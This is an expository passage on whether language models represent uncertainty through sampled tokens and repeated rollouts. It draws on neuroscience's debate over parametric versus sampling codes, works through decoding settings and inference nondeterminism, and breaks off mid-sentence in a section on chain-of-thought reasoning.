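# Sampled tokens and repeated generations as a way for language models to represent uncertainty

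## What does it mean to represent uncertainty by sampling?

A physical system can represent uncertainty about a quantity in two broad ways. It can hold numbers that describe a probability distribution over the quantity, such as a mean and a variance, or it can pass through a series of definite values, visiting each in proportion to its probability. Neuroscientists have argued for more than twenty years over which of these the brain does. The same question applies to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they produce text by random draws and can give different answers to the same prompt. But variable output alone doesn't represent uncertainty. Most of the careful work on what else is needed concerns neurons, and a few terms are enough to apply the question to language models.

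### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network over a sequence of tokens is a *forward pass*. The pass computes a vector of internal values, called an *activation*, at every layer and token position. It ends in a *next-token distribution*, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney". The pass itself is deterministic.

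The random draw comes afterwards, in *decoding*. A separate routine picks one token according to the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Every new forward pass starts from the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far.

Whoever runs the model can reshape the distribution before the draw with a setting called *temperature*. The network gives each token $v$ a score $z_v$, and the decoding routine turns the scores into probabilities by

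$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ the sampler uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The likelier token's probability rises to about 0.84 at $T=0.5$, falls to about 0.60 at $T=2$, and approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero. So the frequencies in a model's output depend partly on the temperature, which is set outside the network.

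Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. One instance of this text is a *trace*. A *rollout* is one complete sampled continuation from a given prefix, through the reasoning to the final answer. Each sampled token joins the prefix and can affect every later token, so two rollouts from the same prompt can end in different answers. The *answer distribution* is the probability of each final answer over all possible rollouts at fixed decoding settings. A single next-token distribution generally doesn't show this, because before the reasoning starts, it gives probabilities for the first token of the reasoning rather than for the answer. The direct way to estimate the answer distribution is to generate many rollouts and count how often each answer appears.

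### Two kinds of code

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) points out that most quantities neuroscientists look for in brain activity, such as the orientation of a striped pattern, are properties of the world, whereas uncertainty about the orientation is a property of the observer's belief. Researchers usually formalize that belief as the *posterior*, the distribution over a hidden quantity $z$ given an observation $o$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $p(o|z)\,p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the prior and $p(o|z)$ is the probability of observing $o$ if the hidden quantity is $z$. Together these two terms make up a *generative model*, a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce what the senses receive.

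In a *parametric code*, one state of the system fixes the parameters of a whole distribution. Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed the best-known case in 2006, the *probabilistic population code*. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the list of spike counts across a group of neurons in a short window, and let $s$ be the quantity in question. Then

$$p(s|\mathbf{r}) \propto g(s)\,\exp(\mathbf{h}(s)\cdot\mathbf{r}).$$

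For each candidate value of $s$, the vector $\mathbf{h}(s)$ holds one weight per neuron, and $g(s)$ collects the terms that do not depend on the activity. The logarithm of the probability is linear in the activity, so some operations require very little computation.

Suppose an animal sees a berry, which is ripe ($s=1$) or unripe ($s=0$), and the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that it's ripe. The simplest parametric code stores one number, 0.7. A population version needs two neurons. If each spike of neuron A adds 0.17 to the log odds of "ripe", each spike of neuron B subtracts 0.17, and $g$ is flat, then nine spikes from A and four from B give log odds of 0.85, which is a probability of 0.70. If smell supplies independent evidence in the same format, with seven spikes for "ripe" and four against, adding the counts gives sixteen and eight, for combined log odds of 1.36 and a probability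 of 0.80. Adding the spikes has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. Doubling the original counts to eighteen and eight raises the probability to 0.85, so in this code higher activity means greater confidence.

A language model's final activation is a population code over the next token, because the model's last step has the same algebraic form. Each token's score is (up to a constant) a weighted sum of the values in that activation, and exponentiating the scores gives the probabilities. It is much harder to establish whether activations also determine a distribution over answers or over facts.

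In a *sampling code*, each state is a draw from the distribution, and the spread of many draws represents the uncertainty. For the berry, ten successive states might be 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Seven of the ten are 1, but no single state is 0.7, so an observer who sees only the fourth state would read "ripe" with no indication of uncertainty.

Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2003), in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, proposed the idea to explain why cortical neurons respond differently each time an experimenter shows the same stimulus. Most researchers treated this variation as noise, but Hoyer and Hyvärinen suggested that it might represent uncertainty. They drew 1,000 posterior samples for each of 50 natural image patches from a simple statistical model of images, and found that the variance of their model neurons rose systematically with the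 mean, much as it does in cortex (though the fitted values did not match the physiological ones). They also pointed to the Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen as a solid object in two ways. Viewers switch between the two readings and spend longer seeing whichever one the drawing favours, as a sampler would if its distribution had two peaks. Fiser, Berkes and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically optimal perception and learning*, developed the proposal into a wider framework that also gave a function to cortical activity in the absence of a stimulus.

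A sampler can draw from a distribution without working it out first. Langevin sampling, a standard scheme, repeatedly nudges the current value towards higher posterior probability and adds a little random noise. Gibbs sampling, another scheme, redraws one variable at a time given the present values of the rest. Both need only local information, and both visit states in proportion to their probability if they run for long enough.

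### What samples cost and what they offer

Time is the obvious cost. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, put the rate in their model at one statistically independent sample every few tens of milliseconds for membrane potentials, and every few hundred for spike counts. Ten independent draws read from spike counts would therefore take a second or more, which is slow for an animal under attack. Hoyer and Hyvärinen had seen the difficulty and offered an alternative, a pool of identical cells that each take one draw at the same instant. That saves time and spends neurons, and it makes dependencies between variables harder to express. (Generating many rollouts in parallel is a fair analogy for the pool, and a single long chain of thought for the sequence.)

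The other drawback of sampling is noise. If each draw has a 0.7 probability of being 1, ten draws contain exactly seven 1s only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. The standard error of the estimated probability is 0.14 after ten draws and still 0.05 after a hundred. An outcome with a probability of 1% is absent from more than a third of runs of a hundred draws. The estimate is even noisier if successive states resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that fades geometrically, thirty states provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

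The number of samples needed depends on what they are for. If the goal is a best guess at $z$, and the posterior has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent samples has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. One sample gives twice the lowest possible error, and ten samples come within 10% of it. Estimating confidence precisely takes many more samples than making a decent guess.

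Samples make it easy to represent uncertainty about many variables at once. Suppose two berries from the same bush are both ripe with probability 0.6, only the first is ripe with probability 0.1, only the second with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.2. Each berry alone is ripe with probability 0.7, but storing only those two numbers loses the connection between the berries, and a system that multiplied them would put the chance that both are ripe at 0.49 instead of 0.6. Sampling both berries together preserves the connection automatically. For twenty berries, the full table of probabilities has over a million independent entries, while each sample is still a list of twenty ones and zeros.

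Samples also give the *marginal*, the distribution of one variable with the others averaged out, without further computation, since one can look at that variable in each draw and ignore the rest. A probabilistic population code needs nonlinear circuitry for the same operation. *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), a joint review by proponents of competing codes, describes one workable method, which multiplies neural responses together and then divides by the pooled activity. Parametric codes can avoid the million-entry table by assuming structure in advance, but assuming independence, as some versions of predictive coding do, discards the dependencies in the two-berry example.

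### A mapping is not enough

Everything so far concerns how to translate activity into a distribution, but activity can be translated into a distribution without representing one. A bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time produces correct samples for the berry, and for every other question whose answer has probability 0.7. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for parametric codes. Suppose a neuron fires in proportion only to the speed of an approaching car. An observer who knows how noisy the neuron is, and how fast cars tend to go, can still compute a full distribution over speeds from its firing rate. If that were enough, every representation would represent a probability distribution.

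Haefner and colleagues say that neural activity represents a distribution if there is a mapping from activity to distributions and the computation that follows is consistent with the rules of probability under that same mapping. They note that the retina already contains probabilistic information, in the sense that a scientist could apply Bayes' rule to it, but they do not call this a representation until something uses it.

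The second condition requires a *reader*, a process that takes the activity as input and uses it as information about uncertainty. For the two-neuron berry code, a reader could be a downstream cell that adds up weighted spikes and triggers eating above a threshold. It can do this at any instant. Reading a sampling code also requires storing several draws, or at least a running tally of them, because the distribution exists only across a stretch of time or across a pool.

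A reader's choice reflects the uncertainty only if it pools samples. Suppose a ripe berry gives the animal 1 unit of benefit and an unripe one does 3 units of harm. If the berry is ripe with probability 0.7, the expected value of eating it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the animal should leave it alone. A reader that acts on a single sample behaves as though it were certain and eats 70% of the time. A reader that pools ten samples from the same sampler eats when at least eight of them are 1, which happens 38% of the time. With a hundred samples, it wrongly eats about 11% of the time.

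Haefner and colleagues observe that the posterior is, in a sense, contained in the circuit and the sensory input that together generate the samples, while downstream neurons receive only the samples. An outside scientist who knows the circuit could write the distribution down exactly, but for the downstream neurons the represented distribution is whatever the samples received so far imply.

Lippl and colleagues think that even requiring that the uncertainty be used is too weak. Suppose an animal estimates a car's speed as a weighted average of its measurement and the typical speed on that road, with weights $1/(1+a)$ and $a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is a rough index of how bad the viewing conditions are. This is a plausible rule of thumb that doesn't involve probabilities, but it is also exactly the Bayesian estimate for a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and Gaussian measurement error with variance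 $a$. Nearly any sensible behaviour is probabilistic inference under some generative model, so consistency with the rules of probability rules out very little unless the generative model is known beforehand. They add that activity which seems to track uncertainty may only track one of its causes, such as darkness or low contrast.

They propose two tests to replace the old criterion. The representation should register uncertainty in the same way whatever its source, and it should help the system learn new tasks that would be harder without it. The tests are demanding, and failing them would not show that a system ignores its uncertainty. But the objection does mean that the Haefner criterion works better as a minimum requirement. Activity represents a distribution only if something reads it, and even then it might just be serving a rule of thumb.

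### One system under both descriptions

A single system can use both codes at once. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, proved this for a standard model of early visual cortex. In the model, an image $\mathbf{I}$ is a weighted sum of learned features plus Gaussian noise, $\mathbf{I} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $\mathbf{A}$ are the features and $\mathbf{x}$ lists how strongly each one is present. So far this is a pure sampling code, because neural activity is a sequence of samples of $\mathbf{x}$ from the posterior given the image.

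Now an experimenter arrives who cares about a different variable $s$, say the orientation of a grating on a screen, and who produces the image $\mathbf{T}(s)$ for each orientation, with added pixel noise of variance $\sigma^2$. What do the samples of $\mathbf{x}$ imply about $s$? Average the samples to get $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The product $\mathbf{A}\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the image as the neurons reconstruct it, and an orientation is more probable the closer its template $\mathbf{T}(s)$ lies to that reconstruction. With Gaussian noise, the log probability contains the squared distance between the two, which expands into three terms:

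$$-\frac{\|\mathbf{T}(s)-\mathbf{A}\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{\mathbf{T}(s)^\top\mathbf{T}(s)}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\mathbf{T}(s)^\top\mathbf{A}\,\bar{\mathbf{x}}}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\mathbf{A}\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The last term doesn't involve $s$, so it drops out. The one before it is linear in the average activity, so it has the form $\mathbf{h}(s)\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ with $\mathbf{h}(s) = \mathbf{T}(s)^\top\mathbf{A}/\sigma^2$. The rest combines with the prior over orientations to form $g(s)$. This gives $p(s|\text{samples}) \propto g(s)\exp(\mathbf{h}(s)\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}})$, which is the formula for a probabilistic population code. The same spikes are therefore samples of the image features and, taken together, parameters of a distribution over orientation.

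The equivalence is exact only with infinitely many samples. In the simulations of Shivkumar and colleagues, the implied belief about orientation was wide and changed from run to run when samples were few. Uncertainty about the features shows up in the variance of the samples, but uncertainty about orientation depends only on their mean, so making the orientation harder to see does not necessarily make neurons more variable. The weights $\mathbf{h}(s)$ also depend on the images in use, so a downstream area that needs orientation in one task and spatial frequency in another must learn a new set for each. The parametric description therefore depends on how a downstream area decodes the activity, just as the sampling description does.

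The connection is even simpler for binary variables. The average of the ten states in the berry code is 0.7, which is the number that the simplest parametric code stores. Any process that keeps a running average of samples has converted a sampling code into a parametric one. The question of whether a system "uses samples" is therefore incomplete without specifying the variable, the stretch of activity and what reads that activity.

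This is partly why the dispute about the brain remains open. Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022) found in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* that activity in the rodent hippocampus, a region that tracks location, fits a code that represents a single position at each moment and uncertainty across successive positions. They found no sign of whole distributions represented at an instant. They also warn that decoding noisy spikes always produces a distribution over positions, whether or not the neurons encoded one. Kuo and Walker (2026) report in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* that nobody has yet run an experiment designed specifically to distinguish the leading hypotheses for early sensory areas, and they work out which stimuli would make such an experiment informative.

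Variability alone doesn't show that a system represents uncertainty by sampling, because it has several possible origins. According to Haefner and colleagues, responses to the same stimulus can vary from trial to trial because of factors such as small eye movements, changes in how the brain represents its prior expectations, and approximate computation in noisy circuits. These factors operate under any code, including parametric codes, in which the variation has no computational role. To treat variation as samples, one has to know where in the system the randomness comes from and what distribution governs it. Both are hard to find out in a brain, but anyone with a language model's weights and decoding settings can look them up.

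## Where can randomness enter a language model?

A forward pass is deterministic, so the only deliberate randomness in ordinary text generation comes from sampling each token. This limits where a language model could hold a sampling code, though less than one might expect.

### What passes from one step to the next

A forward pass consists of matrix products, weighted averages, normalizations and a few simple nonlinear functions. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that none of these steps is random, so the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions give the same output. This is true even of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because the network computes the route from its input.

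Every activation at position $t$ is a function $f(x_{\le t})$ of the text's first $t$ tokens, $x_{\le t}$, and $f$ depends only on the weights. Later tokens can't affect the activation, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

To save work, the software stores two sets of vectors for each position, called *keys* and *values*, which later positions use to retrieve information. This cache carries over from step to step, but it doesn't accumulate randomness. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) proves that the cache is also a deterministic function of the prefix, so recomputing it from the text would give the same numbers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as the state of a dynamical system, whose next state depends only on the current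 state and the incoming token.

To sample a token, the decoding routine can lay the token probabilities end to end along a line of length 1, generate a pseudo-random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and pick the token whose segment contains $u$. The network determines the segment lengths. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) emphasizes that $u$ has nothing to do with language. The next forward pass never receives $u$. The only random thing it receives is which token was chosen, since the prefix had already determined everything else.

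### How much one draw can add

The *entropy* of a distribution is the average surprise of a draw from it, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measured in bits. It is zero when the outcome is certain. Let $X$ be the next token and $S$ the complete internal state after the model has processed it, cache included. Once the prefix is fixed, $S$ is a function of $X$ alone, and a function of a random quantity can't have more entropy than the quantity itself:

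$$H(S \mid x_{\le t}) \le H(X \mid x_{\le t}).$$

A similar limit applies to anything that comes later, such as the final answer $A$. The mutual information $I(X;A)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $A$ from learning $X$, and

$$I(X; A \mid x_{\le t}) = H(X \mid x_{\le t}) - H(X \mid x_{\le t}, A) \le H(X \mid x_{\le t}),$$

because the subtracted entropy can't be negative. So a draw adds, on average, no more information than the entropy of the next-token distribution.

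*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) applies the same inequality to diffusion language models, which generate text by repeated denoising. It also gives a looser upper bound, $\log V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. This is 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whereas a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has only 0.08 bits of entropy. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) extends the bound from tokens to whole steps of a chain of thought and uses it as a basis for removing low-entropy steps.

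The bound covers only the information that chance contributes. A token that was certain in advance adds none, but writing it down may still help the model. When a model multiplies two long numbers, each intermediate digit may be nearly certain given the digits before it, yet later passes can start from those digits instead of working them out again within a single pass.

### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes one token of reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning token is $a$ with probability 0.6 or $b$ with probability 0.4. After $a$, the model answers X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After $b$, it answers X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.8. The overall probability of X is

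$$P(\text{X}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

The first forward pass outputs 0.6 and 0.4. The second outputs 0.9 and 0.1 if the sampler picked $a$, or 0.2 and 0.8 if it picked $b$. About 62% of a large set of rollouts will end in X, although neither forward pass outputs 0.62.

Someone outside the model can calculate 0.62 exactly with three forward passes, one on the prompt and one on each branch. Exact calculation is infeasible for a realistic chain of thought. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of twenty tokens, so in practice one has to estimate the value from rollouts.

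The determinism argument doesn't rule out an activation in the first pass that encodes 0.62. For fixed weights and decoding settings, $P(\text{X})$ is a function of the prompt, just as the 0.6 is. But the first pass can produce the correct output without computing $P(\text{X})$. If the model answered X after $b$ with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, $P(\text{X})$ would be 0.82, and the correct output of the first pass would still be 0.6 and 0.4.

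The bound can also be loose. In the example, the first draw has 0.97 bits of entropy, but learning its result removes an average of only 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

### Drawing one token at a time is exact

Each draw uses probabilities for the next token only, so one might suspect that a text built this way only roughly follows the model's distribution over whole texts. In fact it follows it exactly. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities,

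$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

and a sampler that draws the tokens in order produces each text with exactly that probability, as Aboulalaâ and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, both explain. In the example, the four possible texts $a$X, $a$Y, $b$X and $b$Y come up with probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.32.

Rollouts from a language model are better than samples from Gibbs and Langevin samplers because even the first rollout is an exact draw, and rollouts that use separate random numbers are independent.

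The rollouts are exact samples from the model's distribution over texts, which may or may not match anything one would call its beliefs. Aboulalaâ notes that a probability of 0.7 on a token is an estimate of how often that token comes next, not a degree of belief in a proposition.

### Decoding settings change the distribution

Token-by-token sampling draws exactly from the model's distribution over answers only at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. Most other settings give a different distribution. *Top-p* sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales them to sum to 1 and draws from those. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes it as the extreme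 case where the distribution has all its mass on one token.

In the two-token example the settings have these effects:

| Setting | P(a) | P(X after a) | P(X after b) | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
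| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two top-p rows show that stricter truncation doesn't always move $P(\text{X})$ in the same direction. At $p = 0.9$, the rule removes Y after $a$, which raises $P(\text{X})$. At $p = 0.8$, it also removes X after $b$, and $P(\text{X})$ falls below its original value.

Greedy decoding can even produce the less likely answer. Suppose X followed $a$ with probability 0.55 and never followed $b$. Then $P(\text{X})$ would be 0.33, but greedy decoding would still pick $a$ and then X every time. So a model's answer at temperature zero may not be its most probable one, and repeating the run doesn't show that the alternative was twice as likely.

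Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution, which Karan and Du prove is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Sharpening over whole texts means raising each text's probability to a power, say 2, and rescaling once. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales the next-token probabilities at every step, so it squares the *total* probability of everything that could follow a token. For $b$ in the example, that total gives $(0.08+0.32)^2 = 0.16$, while squaring the texts separately gives $0.08^2 + 0.32^2 = 0.109$. Unlike temperature, whole-text sharpening penalizes tokens whose continuations are uncertain. $P(\text{X})$ is 0.70 at temperature 0.5 and 0.74 under whole-text sharpening. The gap is wider in a similar two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where the token with uncertain continuations has a probability of 0.308 at temperature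 0.5 and 0.213 under whole-text sharpening.

Truncation has a similar problem. After removing tokens at each step, the sampler divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so a text gets a bigger boost at steps where more probability was removed. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse the order of two texts, making the less probable one come up more often. For some models, the divergence from a version that rescales only once, over whole texts, grows in proportion to the maximum text length. In experiments with Pythia, a family of small open models, rescaling only once mostly produced text that was less similar to human writing, which suggests why people accept the distortion.

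Truncation makes it less likely that the model samples an implausible token, which all later tokens would then depend on. In an example by Aboulalaâ, implausible tokens together have a 3% probability at every step, so a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one. Users of commercial models often can't tell which distribution they are sampling from. According to Aboulalaâ, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to temperature 1, DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 with $p = 0.95$, and the closed chat products don't disclose their settings.

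### Differences between supposedly identical runs

A commercial model's answers still vary at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ is 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ is 0.1.

Other users' traffic can slightly change the probabilities a language model computes for a request. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same batch gives the same result every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that in a typical forward pass the variation doesn't come from the parallel units of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a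 popular explanation.

In one test from the post, 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sampled at temperature zero from the open model Qwen3-235B, included 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the model ran with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

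Besides the effects of batching, *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) notes that some processor operations can give different results between identical runs, though forward passes of current models rarely use them. Different types of processor may also use different routines for the same calculation, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). In mixture-of-experts models, batching can change more than rounding because the sub-networks a token passes through can depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

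The effects can be large by the time the model reaches an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of up to 12.6 percentage points when numbers were stored in a common 16-bit format.

So strictly speaking, an activation on a shared server depends on both the prefix and the batch. But this noise is a poor candidate for a sampling code, because its frequencies don't follow the model's probabilities. A rounding difference can change a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied, so "Queens" and "New" must have had nearly equal probabilities. Ordinary sampling would have picked them about equally often, but the batching noise split them 992 to 8, and the split might have been different on a busier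 or quieter server.

### Imitation draws inside the network

A deterministic process can produce output that looks random. The decoder's pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, for example. Hydari and Iqbal explain that resetting this algorithm to the same starting value, or *seed*, reproduces a sampled text exactly if nothing else has changed. A network could in principle use an arbitrary detail of the prompt as a seed in a similar way. It might favour $a$ when the prompt has an even number of commas and $b$ when it has an odd number. Across thousands of prompts, its choices could look just like random samples.

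A deterministic network would make the same pseudo-random choice every time it ran on a given prompt. Getting a second draw would require rewording the prompt or looking at another token position, where the prefix is different. Another part of the network could pool these pseudo-draws across positions, so determinism alone doesn't rule out this way of representing uncertainty. Training on text does little to encourage it in the network's output, however, because the training loss is lowest when the model outputs the true next-token probabilities. A model that put all its probability on a pseudo-random pick would incur a high loss whenever a different token came next. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, doesn't create the same pressure to output the true probabilities.

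One activation might also hold several candidates at once. *Lapras* (2026) describes this for models that reason in *continuous thoughts*, where the network feeds an activation back into itself instead of a sampled token, so one thought can keep probability on several tokens. Suppose an activation lists ten candidate answers, six of them X. This resembles the pool of neurons that Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed, but each of their neurons would draw a new sample every time, while the activation would contain the same list on every pass over the same input. Since that one state fixes the proportions, it is a parametric code, even if it looks like a set of samples.

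### Adding randomness to the network

Engineers can also make the network itself random. *Dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, is a common training technique, and standard software switches it off when the model generates text. They could leave it on, or draw the weights from a distribution. They would then have to decide how often to make a new random draw.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, add a random vector after each normalization layer, a component that rescales activations. They treat each set of vectors as a slightly different model, draw one set at the start of a response and keep it to the end. With $\theta$ for the weights including the random part, the probability of a text is then

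$$p(x_{1:T}) = \int \Big(\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)\Big)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

whereas drawing afresh for every token, as ordinary dropout does, gives

$$p(x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t} \int p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta_t)\, p(\theta_t)\, d\theta_t.$$

Yang and Zhang draw one set of weights and keep it for the whole text because, they argue, each set stands for one coherent hypothesis, and switching partway through can break the logic that connects the text's parts. For example, suppose half the possible networks write distances in metric units 90% of the time, the other half write them in imperial units 90% of the time, and neither takes account of the units already used. In a text with two distances, the units match 82% of the time if one network writes the whole text, but only 50% of the time if a new one is drawn at every token. Yang and Zhang's method also needs little memory. Its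 random vectors take up less than a megabyte, while they estimate that holding a dropout pattern fixed for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 14 gigabytes.

They compared their method with high-temperature sampling on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. With one response per question, accuracy was about the same. When they counted a question as solved if any of several responses was right, their method did better, and its lead grew with the number of responses, so some of the added variation was useful. But they chose the amount of variation by hand and describe the method as Bayesian-inspired, not as exact inference, so the spread of answers partly reflects the amount they chose.

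The earlier argument fails for a model like this, because a second random quantity affects every activation and every cache entry. The bound on what one draw can add holds only for a given set of random vectors. Those vectors don't change within a response, so each pass there is again a fixed function of the prefix.

A researcher could run the prompt from the two-token example through an ordinary model a thousand times and record one particular activation each time. The thousand vectors would be identical apart from rounding, so their spread couldn't represent uncertainty. Determinism rules out fresh random draws inside a pass, and therefore any code that needs repeated passes over the same prefix to give different states. A parametric code is still possible, since that one unchanging vector might determine the 0.62.

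## Does a chain of thought sample the unknowns behind an answer?

The answer to a question often depends on something the question doesn't mention. The climate of France's capital depends on which city is the capital, and a patient's outlook depends on which disease is causing the symptoms. Statisticians call such a quantity a *latent variable*. A model that writes out its reasoning often chooses a value for the latent variable before it answers, and because decoding picks tokens at random, that value can be a random draw. How often each value appears across many chains of thought could then represent uncertainty about the latent variable.

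In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) first made the formal case for this idea. They proposed that reasoning improves answers, even though it brings in no new data, because of how training text is organized. Wikipedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely describes its capital's climate. A model can therefore learn both links well and still be bad at going straight from the country to its capital's climate.

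### One chain is one sample

Take three variables that are each 0 or 1, where A influences B and B influences C. Suppose a model has learned that $P(B{=}1|A{=}1)=0.9$, $P(C{=}1|B{=}1)=0.8$ and $P(C{=}1|B{=}0)=0.1$, but has never seen A and C together. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is a sum over both values of B:

$$P(C{=}1|A{=}1) = 0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

Sampling can replace the sum, as in the earlier two-token example. The model writes a value for B and predicts C from it, so about nine chains in ten give 0.8 and the rest give 0.1. Averaging these predictions over many chains gives a *Monte Carlo* estimate (an average over random draws) of 0.73.

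The reports have a standard deviation of 0.21, so the average of ten chains has a standard error of about 0.07. Counting the sampled answers instead of averaging the final probabilities would double the standard error.

A single chain samples B once, so its text doesn't show that B could easily have come out as 0. Its final probability of 0.8 expresses only the uncertainty that remains once B is settled. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. They write the answer distribution for a prompt $x$ as $m(a|x)=\sum_z \pi(z|x)\,\pi(a|x,z)$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $z$ runs over every possible reasoning trace, of which a completion shows only one.

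Reasoning can also help without any sampling. Greedy decoding would write B = 1 every time and report 0.8. That is 0.07 too high, a squared error of 0.0049, which equals the expected squared error of an average over nine sampled chains. Most of the benefit in this example comes from joining two well-learned links. Sampling matters more when the latent variable is close to a coin flip. If $P(B{=}1|A{=}1)$ were 0.55, the right answer would be 0.485, greedy decoding would still report 0.8, and an average over just two sampled chains would have a lower expected squared error. Sampling makes no difference for "The capital of France is Paris", because a good model writes the same city every time.

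### Three ways to estimate a probability

Prystawski and colleagues compare three estimators. Let $Y_j$ be the variable whose value the model is told, $Y_i$ the target, and $q$ the model's probabilities. *Direct prediction* uses no reasoning:

$$\hat q_D(y_i|y_j) = q(Y_i=y_i \mid Y_j=y_j).$$

*Scaffolded generation* goes through an ideal set of intermediate variables $S$, which screens off the observed variable from the target, as B does for A and C. The model samples a value for each intermediate variable in order, given the values before it, and then predicts the target. The estimate averages $M$ such chains:

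$$\hat q_S(y_i|y_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} q\big(Y_i=y_i \mid \{Y_s=y_s^{(k)}\}_{s\in S},\, Y_j=y_j\big).$$

In *free generation* the model also chooses which variables to write. If $z^{(k)}$ is everything it writes in chain $k$ before it names the target, the estimate is

$$\hat q_F(y_i|y_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} q\big(Y_i=y_i \mid z^{(k)},\, Y_j=y_j\big).$$

Free generation is the closest of these to an ordinary chain of thought.

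### The reasoning gap

Prystawski and colleagues prove that scaffolded generation beats direct prediction in a simple setting. The variables form a chain $Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_N$, each with values in a finite set $\mathcal{X}$, and the training data contain only pairs of neighbours. The model is whichever distribution $q$ minimizes

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of someone who predicts with $q$ when the data come from another distribution. The training data follow $p$, while $u$ is uniform over all sequences, including pairs that never occur in training. The second term therefore pulls the model towards even guesses. For any two variables that aren't neighbours, the theorem states that

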